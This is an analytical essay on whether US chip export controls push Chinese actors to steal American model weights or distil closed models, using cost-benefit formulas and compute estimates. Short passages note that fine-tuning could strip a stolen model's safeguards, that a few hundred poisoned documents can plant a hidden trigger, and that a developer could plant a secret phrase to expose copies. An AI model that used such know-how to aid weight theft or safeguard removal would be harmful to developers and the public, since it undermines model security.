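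Even in AI 2027, the controls are only part of the cause of the theft. Chinese spies have infiltrated OpenBrain for years and regularly steal its algorithmic secrets. Its summary attributes China's lag largely to a lack of compute, but attributes the theft of the weights to China falling behind in software. In a later scenario from the same group, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the Chinese government orders a similar theft when DeepCent is more than six months behind. These scenarios show what some forecasters find plausible, which is weak evidence about what a government would do.

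The Cipher Brief's 2025 opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes how theft could get around the controls. Chinese developers would steal an unreleased American model, then distil it into smaller and cheaper models. The article calls this "take and transfer". Unlike Matheny's short version of the argument, it treats the incentive to steal and the ability to steal as separate questions.

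Some supporters of the controls describe theft as a substitute for buying. Quaggin (2026) quotes John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, as saying that China was willing to "buy what they can, and steal what they cannot". His committee's report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), presents chip purchases, smuggling and distillation as parts of one campaign. Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter because it sells closed models, attributes Chinese developers' success to talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. It wants the government to tighten the controls and disrupt distillation.

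Critics of the controls usually make a different argument. Jensen (2025), in *Protecting Our Edge*, told a House subcommittee that defensive measures such as the AI Diffusion Rule can "backfire" when the United States uses them alone, because they hurt American companies and strain alliances without stopping Chinese theft. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of the most advanced AI. Both arguments are that theft or diffusion continues despite the controls, and neither depends on the controls causing theft.

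A critic of the controls could build a stronger case on Matheny's reasoning. The controls probably delay Chinese developers by a few months to two years. If they also provoke one successful theft of a leading model, China could make up the whole delay in a day. This argument holds only if the controls cause a theft that would not otherwise have happened.

### The premises and the condition for theft

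The argument has five premises:

1. A developer can get a capable model by training one or by stealing one.
2. The controls make training more expensive.
3. The controls do not make theft more expensive.
4. The stolen model is worth having.
5. Whoever is able to steal it responds to the difference in cost.

A would-be thief who weighs costs and benefits will make an attempt if:

p × G > C + F

Here p is the chance of success and G is the gain, or how much better off the thief would be with the stolen model than with the best alternative. C is the cost of the attempt, and F is the penalty, such as sanctions or retaliation, weighted by the chance of getting caught.

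| Term | Effect of the chip controls |
|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | No direct effect; it depends on the attacker's skill and the developer's security |
| Gain (G) | Higher, because training is harder; lower if the thief has too few chips to use the model |
| Cost of the attempt (C) | No direct effect |
| Expected penalty (F) | Could fall or rise, depending on what access to American chips the thief still has |

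The controls make training more expensive, but Beijing adds to the cost by holding back imports of H200s. Part of the incentive to steal therefore comes from Chinese policy. A government desperate for better models could have let those chips in and avoided the risks of attacking an American company.

Chip restrictions do nothing to protect a developer's servers, so the claim that they do not make theft harder seems right. Other export rules could make it harder. The Cipher Brief mentions earlier proposals that would have required American companies to secure models they stored or trained abroad. The government came closest to this with the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which has since been repealed.

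The controls may also change the expected penalty for theft, which Matheny's version leaves out. Once the United States has denied a company its best chips, it can no longer threaten to do so, which makes theft less risky for that company. But a company that still rents Nvidia chips abroad or hopes for H200 licences could lose those options if BIS put it on the Entity List. Partial controls may therefore deter theft better than a total ban.

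### Why a higher payoff may not mean more theft

Raising the gain from theft changes a decision only if the thief would otherwise have stayed away. Rearranging the condition gives the lowest chance of success at which an attempt is worthwhile:

p = (C + F) / G

The table shows what would happen if the controls doubled the gain. The dollar figures are illustrative, except those in the first case, which roughly follow Matheny's.

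| Gain without controls | Gain with controls | Cost of attempt | Expected penalty | Lowest worthwhile chance without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $600 million | $3 million | none | 1% | 0.5% |
| $3 billion | $6 billion | $3 million | none | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| $300 million | $600 million | $3 million | $100 million | 34% | 17% |

A gain of $3 billion is a thousand times the cost of the attempt, and gains of that size are plausible now that leading developers spend billions on compute. At that ratio, doubling the gain matters only to an attacker whose chance of success is between 0.05 and 0.1 per cent. A competent intelligence service would try with or without the controls. The larger the gain is relative to the cost in Matheny's comparison, the less the controls affect the decision to attempt theft.

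But if an attacker expects to lose $100 million through sanctions or retaliation, doubling the gain makes theft worthwhile when the chance of success is between 17 and 34 per cent, which is a much more realistic range. The controls are therefore most likely to encourage theft by actors that are capable of it but have held back for fear of the consequences.

A higher payoff could also lead an attacker that was already trying to steal a model to try harder. Suppose an extra $10 million would raise its chance of success from 10 to 12 per cent. If a successful theft is worth $300 million, the extra two percentage points are worth $6 million, which is less than they cost. If it is worth $600 million, they are worth $12 million, and the extra spending is justified. This supports the proponents' case better than treating the attacker's decision as only whether to steal, but it assumes that spending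 more raises the chance of success.

Money may not buy much if the attacker lacks skilled people or access. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive wrote with RAND, describes 38 ways to attack a developer. The report estimates which would be feasible for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states, and defines five levels of security. In AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches the third level by mid-2026. That level is meant to stop insiders and the best criminal groups, and only the fourth and fifth would protect OpenBrain against states.

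Matheny's figure of a few million dollars also leaves out the cost of preparation. In the AI 2027 scenario, the Chinese theft relies on spies who have been inside the company for years. Russia tries to steal the same model and fails because it started too late and had not infiltrated the right places. A state that already has spies in position has spent most of the money, so one more operation is cheap. For any other state, a higher payoff does little to improve its chances of success this year, though it might lead the state to recruit more spies for later.

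If American security is very weak, even a lack of skill may not prevent theft. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites a Gladstone AI report, according to which Chinese intelligence can probably already access important secrets, including model weights. If that is right, the controls add little to the risk of theft, since China already has access and the payoff was already high. Arnold also points out that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months. A developer's security therefore probably affects whether a theft succeeds far more than any likely change in chip policy would.

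A thief may also have only one chance, as in the AI 2027 scenario. A higher payoff then cannot lead to more thefts, but it can affect when the country steals. A country that is falling behind quickly might steal now because it needs the help immediately. Or it might wait if it expects a much better model soon, at the risk that the developer improves its security first.

### Whether companies or the state would steal

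Chinese developers may be unable to steal model weights themselves, even if they have the need to steal that Matheny described. Distillation requires only accounts, money and some programming, and Just Security's account of distillation campaigns names companies but no intelligence service. Copying a leading model's weights from a well-defended server requires the most capable attackers, most of which are states.

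The argument works only if a company's shortage of chips influences which targets the state chooses. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* asserts that it does, describing a campaign in which Chinese developers steal with the support of the Communist Party's security apparatus. AI 2027 avoids relying on this link because, in its scenario, the Chinese government starts to nationalise AI research before the theft, which makes the company's need for better models the government's own.

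Chinese developers and the Chinese government have different interests. A developer wants a model that it can sell or use to train its next one. The government may want one for military planning or hacking, or may only want to know what American models can do. It may also have objectives that make more compute or a stolen model less attractive, as its limits on H200 imports show. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, they should also value the best model less than American strategists assume.

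A state may want American weights even if its companies have plenty of chips, and lifting the controls would then leave much of its motive intact. But a state that had decided to support its AI companies would have more reason to steal for them when they were short of chips. Which of these describes China depends on how closely its intelligence agencies follow industrial policy, and none of the argument's proponents gives direct evidence that they do so in the case of weight theft.

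### Open weights as a cheaper substitute

Developers can use published weights without risking a penalty, but the premise that they must either train a model or steal one omits this option. Published weights reduce the gain from theft because a developer that decides not to steal can still get a good model.

Suppose a stolen model would be worth V to an actor, training an equally good one would cost T, and the best free model is worth W. Without theft, the actor would choose whichever of V − T and W is larger. The gain from a successful theft is therefore:

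G = the smaller of T and V − W

Suppose a stolen model is worth $1 billion and the controls raise the cost of training from $300 million to $600 million. If there is no free model, the gain from theft doubles from $300 million to $600 million. But if a free model is worth $800 million, the gain is $200 million both before and after the controls, because an actor who didn't steal would download the free model rather than train one at either cost.

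The formula also implies a limit on how much the controls can increase the gain from stealing a model. Once training costs more than the model is worth, raising the cost further does not increase that gain.

How closely this example matches reality depends on what the actor wants. Since January 2026, open models have been about four months behind closed ones on average. A company that needs a customer-service chatbot would gain almost nothing from a stolen model, because an open one is good enough, but a military hacking unit could benefit greatly from a few months' advantage in finding software flaws.

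Open weights also help the leading Chinese developers less than they help other companies, because those developers make most of the best open models themselves. Moonshot made Kimi K3, so it gains nothing by downloading it. It could learn something from a rival's open model, but to catch up with the American leaders it would need something better than either.

The controls may weaken this substitute over time. If they delay Chinese open models, the best free model will be worth less. In the example, a fall in its value from $800 million to $700 million would raise the gain from theft from $200 million to $300 million. Publishing the weights of strong American models could limit that fall and so reduce the incentive to steal closed models, but it would also give those weights to Chinese developers.

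### Lohn's account of China's motives

Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on 30 April 2026 that China had until recently had only limited reasons to steal AI (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He thought this was changing mainly because the best models had begun to give an advantage in hacking. The year before, a system from the company XBow had topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws, ahead of every human.

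Lohn's example of a new target was Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the public could not use at the time. He said China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do. He added that companies such as Anthropic also held lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which made the companies attractive to hackers regardless of what happened to the model.

This motive has almost nothing to do with chips. China would want to examine a secret American model even if its developers could buy every accelerator they wanted, and examining a model takes far less compute than serving it to millions of users. Open weights do not help either, because China cannot learn from them what a particular closed model can do. Lohn's claim that theft is the only way is a little too strong, because China could test the model without copying the weights if a spy took over the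 account of an organisation with early access.

Lohn also gave reasons why China might not want American models. He thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while Chinese developers seek wide adoption by offering free models that are good enough for many uses. Stolen weights would not suit that strategy well, because a company could hardly publish them as its own without exposing the theft. It could distil them first, as The Cipher Brief suggests, but the resulting model would lose some of the quality that made the original worth stealing.

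Beijing might not trust a stolen model. Lohn notes that China is denied American AI services and also blocks them itself, and that its government worries about the worldview foreign developers build into their systems. He cites research showing that adding as few as 250 documents to the training data can plant a hidden trigger in a model. Code that leaked from Anthropic in the spring of 2026 reportedly included a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product. A thief who suspects such traps would have to test the weights before relying on them for anything important. That reduces the gain, G, but does not make theft pointless.

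Lohn nevertheless has no doubt that China is trying to acquire American AI. He says it has recruited or coerced researchers, and that its companies have smuggled billions of dollars' worth of chips although both governments restricted the trade. He says the theft of weights, methods and chips is meant both to help Chinese industry and to weaken American companies' markets and influence. A shortage of chips strengthens the first motive much more than the second, since China could want to undercut American companies however many chips it had.

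Restrictions on models can create a motive for theft more directly than restrictions on chips. On 12 June 2026 the US government put Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls, which it later removed, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026). Such controls remove a lawful way to use the model that a thief might want. They probably changed little for China in this case, because Anthropic already refused to sell Claude there, and Z.ai and Moonshot released capable open models at almost the same time.

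## What a stolen model is worth without the chips to run it

Stolen weights are useless without accelerators to run them, so a developer that steals a model because it is short of chips may also have too few chips to use it. That would weaken the argument that export controls encourage theft, which assumes that a stolen model is worth having.

Stolen weights are a substitute for the chips needed to train a model of the same quality, since whoever has the weights can skip that training. They are also a complement to the chips that run the model, since the weights are more useful with more of those chips. Export controls reduce the supply of chips for both purposes, so they can make stolen weights either more valuable, because training a comparable model is harder, or less valuable, because running the stolen one is harder.

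### Who makes each point

People who work on AI security usually stress that stealing a model spares the thief from having to train one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes weights as the product of a developer's entire investment, which a thief avoids paying for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that closed models are on average more capable than open ones, which makes them attractive to everyone from amateur hackers to states. By CSIS's figures, anyone who had stolen GPT-4 would have avoided a training run on about 25,000 chips.

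*AI Security Priorities* also warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That overstates what China could gain at present. Its models trail American ones by about half a year, so stealing a released model could erase at most that lead. An unreleased model would be worth somewhat more.

The point about running costs comes mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), which describes a scenario where training compute stops growing at about the level of GPT-5 while developers use 100 times as much inference for each task. Inference would then make up most of the cost of operating a model at scale, and a thief would still have to pay for all of that inference. The same chips could also run only a hundredth as many copies of the model.

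*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that even if one country steals another's model, the country with more chips and electricity can get more out of it. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China. If both countries devoted the same share of their compute to running the same model, the United States could run about 16 copies for every Chinese one.

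Ord's scenario has come only partly true because training has kept growing too, so a thief still avoids the large cost of training a model. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had 1 trillion weights in 2025, and Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion a year later.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the value a developer gets from a model depends on the model's quality and the number of chips running it:

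value = quality × chips running the model

With 100 chips, the developer uses 50 to train its own model, which reaches a quality of 6, and runs it on the other 50, for a value of 6 × 50 = 300. If it steals the American model instead, which has a quality of 10, it can run that model on all 100 chips, for a value of 10 × 100 = 1,000, a gain of 700.

Now suppose the controls leave the developer with 50 chips. Its own model reaches a quality of only 4 and runs on 25 chips, so it is worth 4 × 25 = 100. The stolen model, with a quality of 10, would run on all 50 chips and be worth 10 × 50 = 500, a gain of 400.

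Some uses need only a few chips, no matter how many the developer owns. The last two rows of the table show a task that takes 10 chips.

| Use | Chips owned | Value of own model | Value of stolen model | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many chips as possible | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 700 | 3.3 |
| As many chips as possible | 50 | 100 | 500 | 400 | 5 |
| 10 chips | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 1.7 |
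| 10 chips | 50 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 2.5 |

When the developer uses every chip it has, scarcity lowers the gain from theft, because the stolen model runs on fewer chips. Even if 50 chips were too few to train any model, the gain would be 500, still less than the 700 without scarcity. In the 10-chip task, the developer has enough chips either way, so the gain depends only on how much better the stolen model is than the developer's own, and scarcity makes that difference larger.

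The gain in the condition for theft, p × G > C + F, should be an absolute amount, because the cost of an attack and the expected penalty are absolute amounts too. Scarcity raises the ratio in both uses, so looking only at ratios would wrongly suggest that the controls always encourage theft. The ratio is a better guide to the behaviour of a developer in trouble, since a company that will fail without a better model may take a bigger risk for a gain of 400 than a comfortable company would for 700.

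### Two assumptions that can reverse the result

The example assumes that the stolen model needs no more chips per answer than the developer's own. If it instead needs three times as many, its value falls to 333 with 100 chips and 167 with 50, so the developer gains 33 from theft with 100 chips and 67 with 50. Scarcity now raises the gain even in large-scale use. Ord is right that high running costs make theft less attractive, but in this example they discourage a developer with plenty of chips more than one with few.

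The example also assumes that the controls reduce training and inference capacity equally, but they mainly limit processing speed, which matters most for training, while inference often depends on memory bandwidth. For this reason, AI 2027's compute forecast uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many research agents a company can run. Nvidia's H20, which American rules allowed into China for much of 2024 and 2025, is weak for training but good for inference.

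Suppose the developer keeps 100 chips, but they become so much worse for training that its own model reaches a quality of 4 instead of 6. It still runs that model on 50 chips, so the model is worth 200. The stolen model would still be worth 1,000, so the gain from stealing it rises from 700 to 800. Controls that restrict training more than inference are therefore more likely to encourage theft than controls that restrict both equally. Letting China buy chips that are good only for inference makes a stolen model more useful there.

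### How many chips it takes to load a model

A thief first needs enough memory to hold the weights. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An eight-chip H200 server has 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes of memory, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide for users of a Bulgarian supercomputer, so in principle the weights fit on one server.

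By default, vLLM, a widely used program for running models, uses only 90 per cent of the chips' memory, or 1,015 gigabytes. Once the model is loaded, only 15 gigabytes are left for the text it is processing. vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Instruct* therefore recommends 16 chips, either H800s or H200s, to run Kimi K2 at eight bits.

A thief could shrink the model by storing each weight in fewer bits, though this usually lowers its quality somewhat. Discoverer reports that a version of Kimi K2.6 with four-bit weights needs about 640 gigabytes of memory, which a single server can provide.

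Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD (2026), even though it stores most of its weights in four bits. That is too large for one H200 server. AMD ran it on eight of its own MI355X chips, which each have more than twice the memory of an H200 but are too powerful to qualify for case-by-case export licences for China. Nvidia's deployment guide for Kimi K3 calls for 32 H200s.

American developers do not publish the size of their closed models, so a stolen one could need more than 32 H200s, but it would still need only a tiny fraction of the chips already in China. Thirty-two H200s have about 4 per cent of the computing power at which the November 2026 rule requires a licence for remote access. No realistic tightening of the chip controls would stop a Chinese intelligence agency from loading a stolen model.

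### Serving millions of users

Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces figures that DeepSeek published for one day in February 2025. DeepSeek used an average of about 227 servers with eight H800s each, or about 1,800 chips, to process 608 billion input tokens and generate 168 billion output tokens. If each user received 5,000 tokens that day, which is only a guess, DeepSeek had about 34 million users and needed roughly 50 chips per million users.

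OpenAI uses far more chips per user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 the company had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s, which it used both for research and to serve around one billion users. If half of that computing power went to serving users, OpenAI needed 850 chips per million users, 17 times as many as DeepSeek. OpenAI probably ran larger models and offered more services. At these two rates, serving 100 million people with a stolen model would take between 5,000 and 85,000 chips.

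Large Chinese companies have enough chips for the lower end of the range, but they already use them for other things. A company that serves users with a stolen model instead of its own still needs chips to serve them, so it mainly saves the cost of training its own model.

### Running thousands of research agents

Estimates for research agents vary much more. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) measured how fast 128 H200s could run Kimi K2. The 96 chips that generated the answers produced a total of 288,000 tokens a second. If each agent generated 20 tokens a second, about the speed DeepSeek gave its users, the 128 chips could in principle run 14,400 agents at once.

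But LMSYS used inputs of only 2,000 tokens, and it mentions reports that inputs in agent tasks average 30,000 to 50,000. Longer inputs take up more memory, so if memory is the limit, the same chips could run 15 to 25 times fewer agents, or roughly 600 to 1,000.

Others have estimated how much human work a chip could replace. Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, calculates that half an hour on an H100 equals an hour of expert work, though only for tasks that models can already do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that a company able to perform 10²⁵ operations a day could replace about 7 million workers, again only for some tasks. About 117,000 H100s running at full speed could do this, so each would replace about 60 workers. A cruder method in the same article, which compares chips with the human brain, gives about 100,000 workers, or roughly one per chip.

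| Method | Agents or workers per chip | Chips for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the human brain | about 1 | about 10,000 |
| Milkweed | about 2 | about 5,000 |
| LMSYS's measurements, adjusted for long inputs | 4.5 to 7.5 | 1,300 to 2,200 |
| Epoch AI | about 60 | about 170 |

The rows count slightly different things, since one agent may do more or less work than one person. Kimi K2 is also easier to run than newer models such as Kimi K3, which uses about 103 billion weights for each token, three times as many as K2. A thief that wanted 10,000 research agents would probably need thousands of chips.

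### How a shortage affects each use

| Use of the stolen model | Chips needed | Effect of a chip shortage on the gain from theft |
|---|---|---|
| Studying it | 8 to 32 | Little or none |
| Selected cyber operations | Tens to hundreds | Probably raises it |
| Automated research | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Could raise or lower it |
| Mass service | Thousands to hundreds of thousands | Usually lowers it |

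A government that steals a closed American model to find out what it can do, the motive Lohn described, needs only enough chips to load and test it, so the controls hardly affect this use. The weights would tell the government less about how to build such a model. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that they reveal the architecture but little else about the developer's methods. The one exception he mentions is a model trained on its developer's internal documents, which might disclose trade secrets to anyone who asked the right questions.

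Cyber operations against a few important targets resemble the 10-chip task. Ord makes an exception for such uses, since a thief who wants very good results on a small number of tasks can afford the inference. But that actor could also leave the American model alone and let a weaker one work longer on each problem. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's report, gives a rule of thumb for this trade-off. It measures both kinds of compute in factors of ten:

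effective factors of ten = factors of ten in training + 0.7 × factors of ten in inference

By this rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 27 times as much inference to perform equally well (10^(1/0.7) ≈ 27). A job that takes 10 chips with the stolen model would take about 270 with the weaker one. Stolen weights therefore save inference chips as well as training chips, which matters more to an actor that has few of either. The rule has limits, because many ways of using extra inference eventually stop helping.

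An intelligence service could probably get 270 chips for an important operation, whatever the export rules. The controls would affect it mainly by weakening the best Chinese models. If they delay those models by half a year, a hacking unit without stolen weights has to work with models half a year behind the ones it would otherwise have.

A chip shortage most clearly reduces the value of a stolen model when the thief wants to serve it to many users. Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. This argument applies less to China, because the leading American developers do not sell their services there. A Chinese company would still have to compete with good, free Chinese models. It would also risk exposure, because the American developer could have trained its model to react to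 a secret phrase and could type that phrase into the Chinese service.

Banerjee thinks the most valuable target is an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. He gives the example of a model that makes its developer's research five times as fast. A country that stole it could catch up quickly or even take the lead.

Using a stolen model to automate AI research is hard without chips. Agents can think of experiments and write the code, but running the experiments takes compute, and this research already uses more of it than final training runs do. A developer short of chips would soon have more ideas than it could test. It would still benefit if the agents chose better experiments or found ways to train models with less compute. It could also stop training its own model at the stolen model's level and use those chips for research. Whether a shortage raises or lowers the gain from the stolen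 model therefore depends on how much good ideas can replace experiments, which nobody outside the leading companies can measure well.

### How quickly a stolen model ages

A thief gets one version of a model, while its developer goes on to build better ones. Chinese developers trail by only about half a year, so their own models would match a stolen one in about that time. If the thief needed months to start using the model, the theft would give them an advantage for even less time.

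Research is the main exception. If a stolen model made research 50 per cent faster, roughly as in the AI 2027 scenario, a developer would do nine months' work in six and keep the extra three months of progress after the model was out of date.

The training cost a thief avoids also falls with time. Forethought cites an estimate that better algorithms and cheaper chips cut the cost of training a model of a given quality by a factor of about four a year. At that rate, a model that would cost $400 million to reproduce on the day of the theft would cost $200 million after six months and $100 million after a year.

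The cost of reproducing a model may fall more slowly for Chinese developers because the controls keep the newest chips from them. According to RAND, better algorithms halve the necessary compute about every eight months. If Chinese developers benefited only from those improvements, the same model would still cost about $140 million to reproduce after a year. Stolen weights would therefore keep their value a little longer under a chip shortage.

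### The compute needed to adapt a stolen model

A thief may want to train the model further before using it, for example to remove its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the program also stores a record of recent adjustments. A model with a trillion weights would therefore need 16 terabytes, which would take at least 114 H200s to hold. vLLM recommends 16 H200s for running the model.

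Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a much smaller set of added ones, which takes little more memory than running the model. A thief with a few dozen chips could probably remove the model's safeguards this way. Larger changes, such as teaching the model a new field, would take more chips and time.

### Does distillation save chips?

Distillation saves some compute but also uses some. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that distillation on a large scale "requires access to advanced chips", and that the controls therefore limit it as well as ordinary training. Anthropic supports the controls and published no figures for the compute involved. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes the same point but cites Anthropic, so it is not separate evidence.

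The claim is only partly right. Training on the answers takes little compute. Building the base model takes a lot, and so does any later reinforcement learning, in which the student model has to produce huge numbers of attempts on its own developer's chips. CNAS argues more carefully that the controls limit how much computing power Chinese developers have to train on the answers and then offer the improved model to many users.

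CNAS also notes that American chips generate the answers, which frees Chinese developers' own chips for other work. That saving is small. At the speed LMSYS measured for Kimi K2 on 128 H200s, a developer could have generated the 150 billion to 400 billion tokens in Anthropic's February count in 6 to 16 days. LMSYS estimates a cost of about $0.21 per million output tokens, or $84,000 for 400 billion, although long inputs would raise it. Distillers want Claude's answers because they are better than their own models' answers.

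Training on a stronger model's answers does not always produce a better student model. IAPS warns that the teacher's answers can interact unpredictably with what the student has already learned, and that distillation may not help with reinforcement learning. The second concern looks weaker, because Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has improved its model through distillation, others can distil that model without using an American service.

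A developer could also combine the two methods by stealing the weights and using the stolen model as a teacher. The developer would see the model's full reasoning and the probability of every possible token, which the American company does not show its customers, and would not need accounts that the company could close. It would have to generate the teacher's answers on its own chips, but if the stolen model ran as fast as Kimi K2, 128 H200s could generate them in a couple of weeks. The developer could then train a smaller model, which would be weaker than the original but need fewer chips per user. A company with few chips could then offer some of the stolen model's abilities to many people.

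## Evidence on whether chip scarcity drives theft

If a shortage of chips drives theft, attempts to steal American models should increase after the United States tightens its export controls and decrease after it loosens them. Developers with few chips should also make more attempts, for their size, than developers with many.

Several other causes could produce part of the same pattern, but each also predicts something that chip scarcity does not.

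| Other explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| American models became more valuable | Attempts increase when a better model comes out, including attempts by developers with plenty of chips |
| American companies withheld their best models | Distillation of those models stops, since nobody can query them, but attempts to copy their weights increase |
| Detection improved | Reported cases increase when a company improves its monitoring, and older attempts come to light |
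| Good training data were scarce | Developers without data of their own distil most, and stop when they can buy data |

American companies have published counts for distillation but not for attempts to copy weights. Even a clear link between chip scarcity and distillation would be only indirect evidence about weight theft.

### Timing

Chinese economic espionage is much older than the chip controls. Lohn mentions the Titan Rain attacks on the US government and defence contractors more than twenty years ago, and Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from large American technology companies in 2009. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi reached an agreement on economic espionage, and Lohn remembers hoping that China would stop hacking companies to help its own industry. He sees less optimism today. China evidently stole from American companies without a chip shortage, though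 a shortage could still make it steal more.

Comparing theft before and after the chip controls is nearly impossible because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than two months after BIS issued the first controls. Chinese developers never had a long period in which they could both buy the best American chips and copy a popular American chatbot. US agencies say that systematic extraction began in 2024. By then BIS had tightened the controls, but OpenAI had also released GPT-4, which was far more worth copying than earlier models.

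The United States began to allow H200 sales to China in January 2026, but Chinese developers remained as short of chips as before through July. Lohn notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate in April that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August. Anthropic's count of suspicious exchanges with Claude was nearly 12 times as high in September as in February, but the exchanges in its September report took place between May and July, before those chips arrived. The increase therefore does not contradict the theory that chip scarcity drives theft.

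The same thing happened in 2025, when Washington let H20 sales resume and Beijing refused the imports. Neither episode shows what Chinese developers would do if they had plenty of American chips, so the prediction that loosening export controls reduces theft remains untested.

Over shorter periods, the value of the models explains the timing of distillation better than chip scarcity does. MiniMax allegedly switched much of its distillation to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release, although no chip rule had changed. A chip shortage might explain why MiniMax was distilling at all, but not why it switched so quickly.

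The November 2026 rule on remote access tightens the controls, and it affects Moonshot and Alibaba most. If scarcity drives distillation, these two companies should try harder to distill American models in 2027 than their Chinese rivals do. Because American safeguards tightened at about the same time, a useful test would have to count blocked requests and closed accounts as well as successful exchanges.

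### Why reported cases do not give a rate

The public learns of an attempt only if someone detects it and then discloses it:

reported cases = attempts × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose thieves make 40 attempts a year, and companies detect 10 per cent of them and disclose half of those they detect. The public then hears of two cases. If companies improve their monitoring and detect 30 per cent, the public hears of six, although the number of attempts has not changed. If attempts also fell by half, reported cases would still rise from two to three.

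Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the 80-fold rise in its counts for DeepSeek came from better tracing of accounts. The counts also cover different periods. They include only Anthropic's service, so a developer that switched from distilling OpenAI's models to distilling Anthropic's would appear to have just started.

The problem is worse for model weights. None of the accusations against Chinese developers described so far involves copied weights, but a successful thief would try to leave no trace, and a company that discovered a theft might keep it quiet. If each theft had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, there would be a 35 per cent chance that ten thefts all stayed secret (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The lack of known cases therefore can't show that weight theft is rare, let alone whether the controls made it more common.

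Better incident reporting would provide more evidence on theft. Lohn says that California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require incident reports only in general terms. He suggests that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, might direct AI companies to report breaches. Such a directive would increase the share of cases disclosed, but not the share detected.

### Which developers distil

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of China's leading AI laboratories in 2026, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which Anthropic had accused of adversarial distillation in February. He argues that the practice is mainly a way to get data. These three independent companies struggle to find good training data, whereas laboratories inside Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can use data from the rest of the business. Distillation gives the independents worked examples of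 step-by-step reasoning for the later stages of training, which is the data they lack most.

Xu also rejects the common view that China's large population gives it more data for AI. He found no Chinese equivalent of the American companies that pay software engineers and consultants to produce and check training examples. One team told him it had tried Chinese data vendors, but their data was too poor to be worth the money.

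Xu's explanation fits the earlier calculation that the distillers could easily have generated as much text on their own chips, though not of the same quality. But his evidence comes largely from conversations with the accused companies, and a shortage of data is a more sympathetic reason for distilling than saving money. He gives no figures for how much data or compute each lab had.

Around June, Xu wrote that Anthropic had not publicly caught any of the large companies distilling, though he allowed that they might do it too. Anthropic's September report weakened his distinction between large companies and independent laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, four-fifths of the total for the four developers whose counts are known. Alibaba has its own data and better access to chips than the independents, so its behaviour also fits poorly with the theory that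 chip scarcity drives theft.

Alibaba's case fits both theories, so it cannot show which is right. A large company may distil a lot simply because the answers are cheap, so Anthropic's counts of how much a company distils do not measure how badly it needs to. Alibaba could also have plenty of data from online shopping and still lack the examples of good programming it wanted. It may have been short of compute too, since it reportedly trained its latest models in Southeast Asia.

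Independent Chinese laboratories may lack chips as well as data, and either shortage could explain why they distil other companies' models. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Beijing approved purchases of H200s by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which suggests that the independents were at a disadvantage in getting chips. Separating the two explanations would require evidence from an independent laboratory with many chips and poor data, or from a large company's laboratory with good data and few chips.

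Published compute figures allow only a rough comparison of three independents. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the research spending Denain and Wu estimated would pay for about 12,000 chips all year at Z.AI and 8,000 at MiniMax. SemiAnalysis attributed about 60,000 chips to DeepSeek and its parent company, including older chips and any that the parent used for trading. The daily rate in the last column assumes that the exchanges were spread evenly over the period Anthropic gave.

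| Developer | Rough number of chips | Exchanges with Claude, February 2026 report | Exchanges per day, September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 60,000 | 150,000 | about 860,000 |
| Z.AI | 12,000 | not accused | about 56,000 |
| MiniMax | 8,000 | more than 13 million | – |

In February the company with the fewest chips had by far the most exchanges, which fits the theory that chip scarcity drives theft. By September DeepSeek was making about 15 times as many exchanges a day as Z.AI, although DeepSeek probably had several times as many chips. A change in chip supplies is unlikely to be the cause, because the order changed within seven months. Anthropic may also have picked an unusually busy fortnight for DeepSeek. With so few companies and such rough figures, the comparison supports neither theory.

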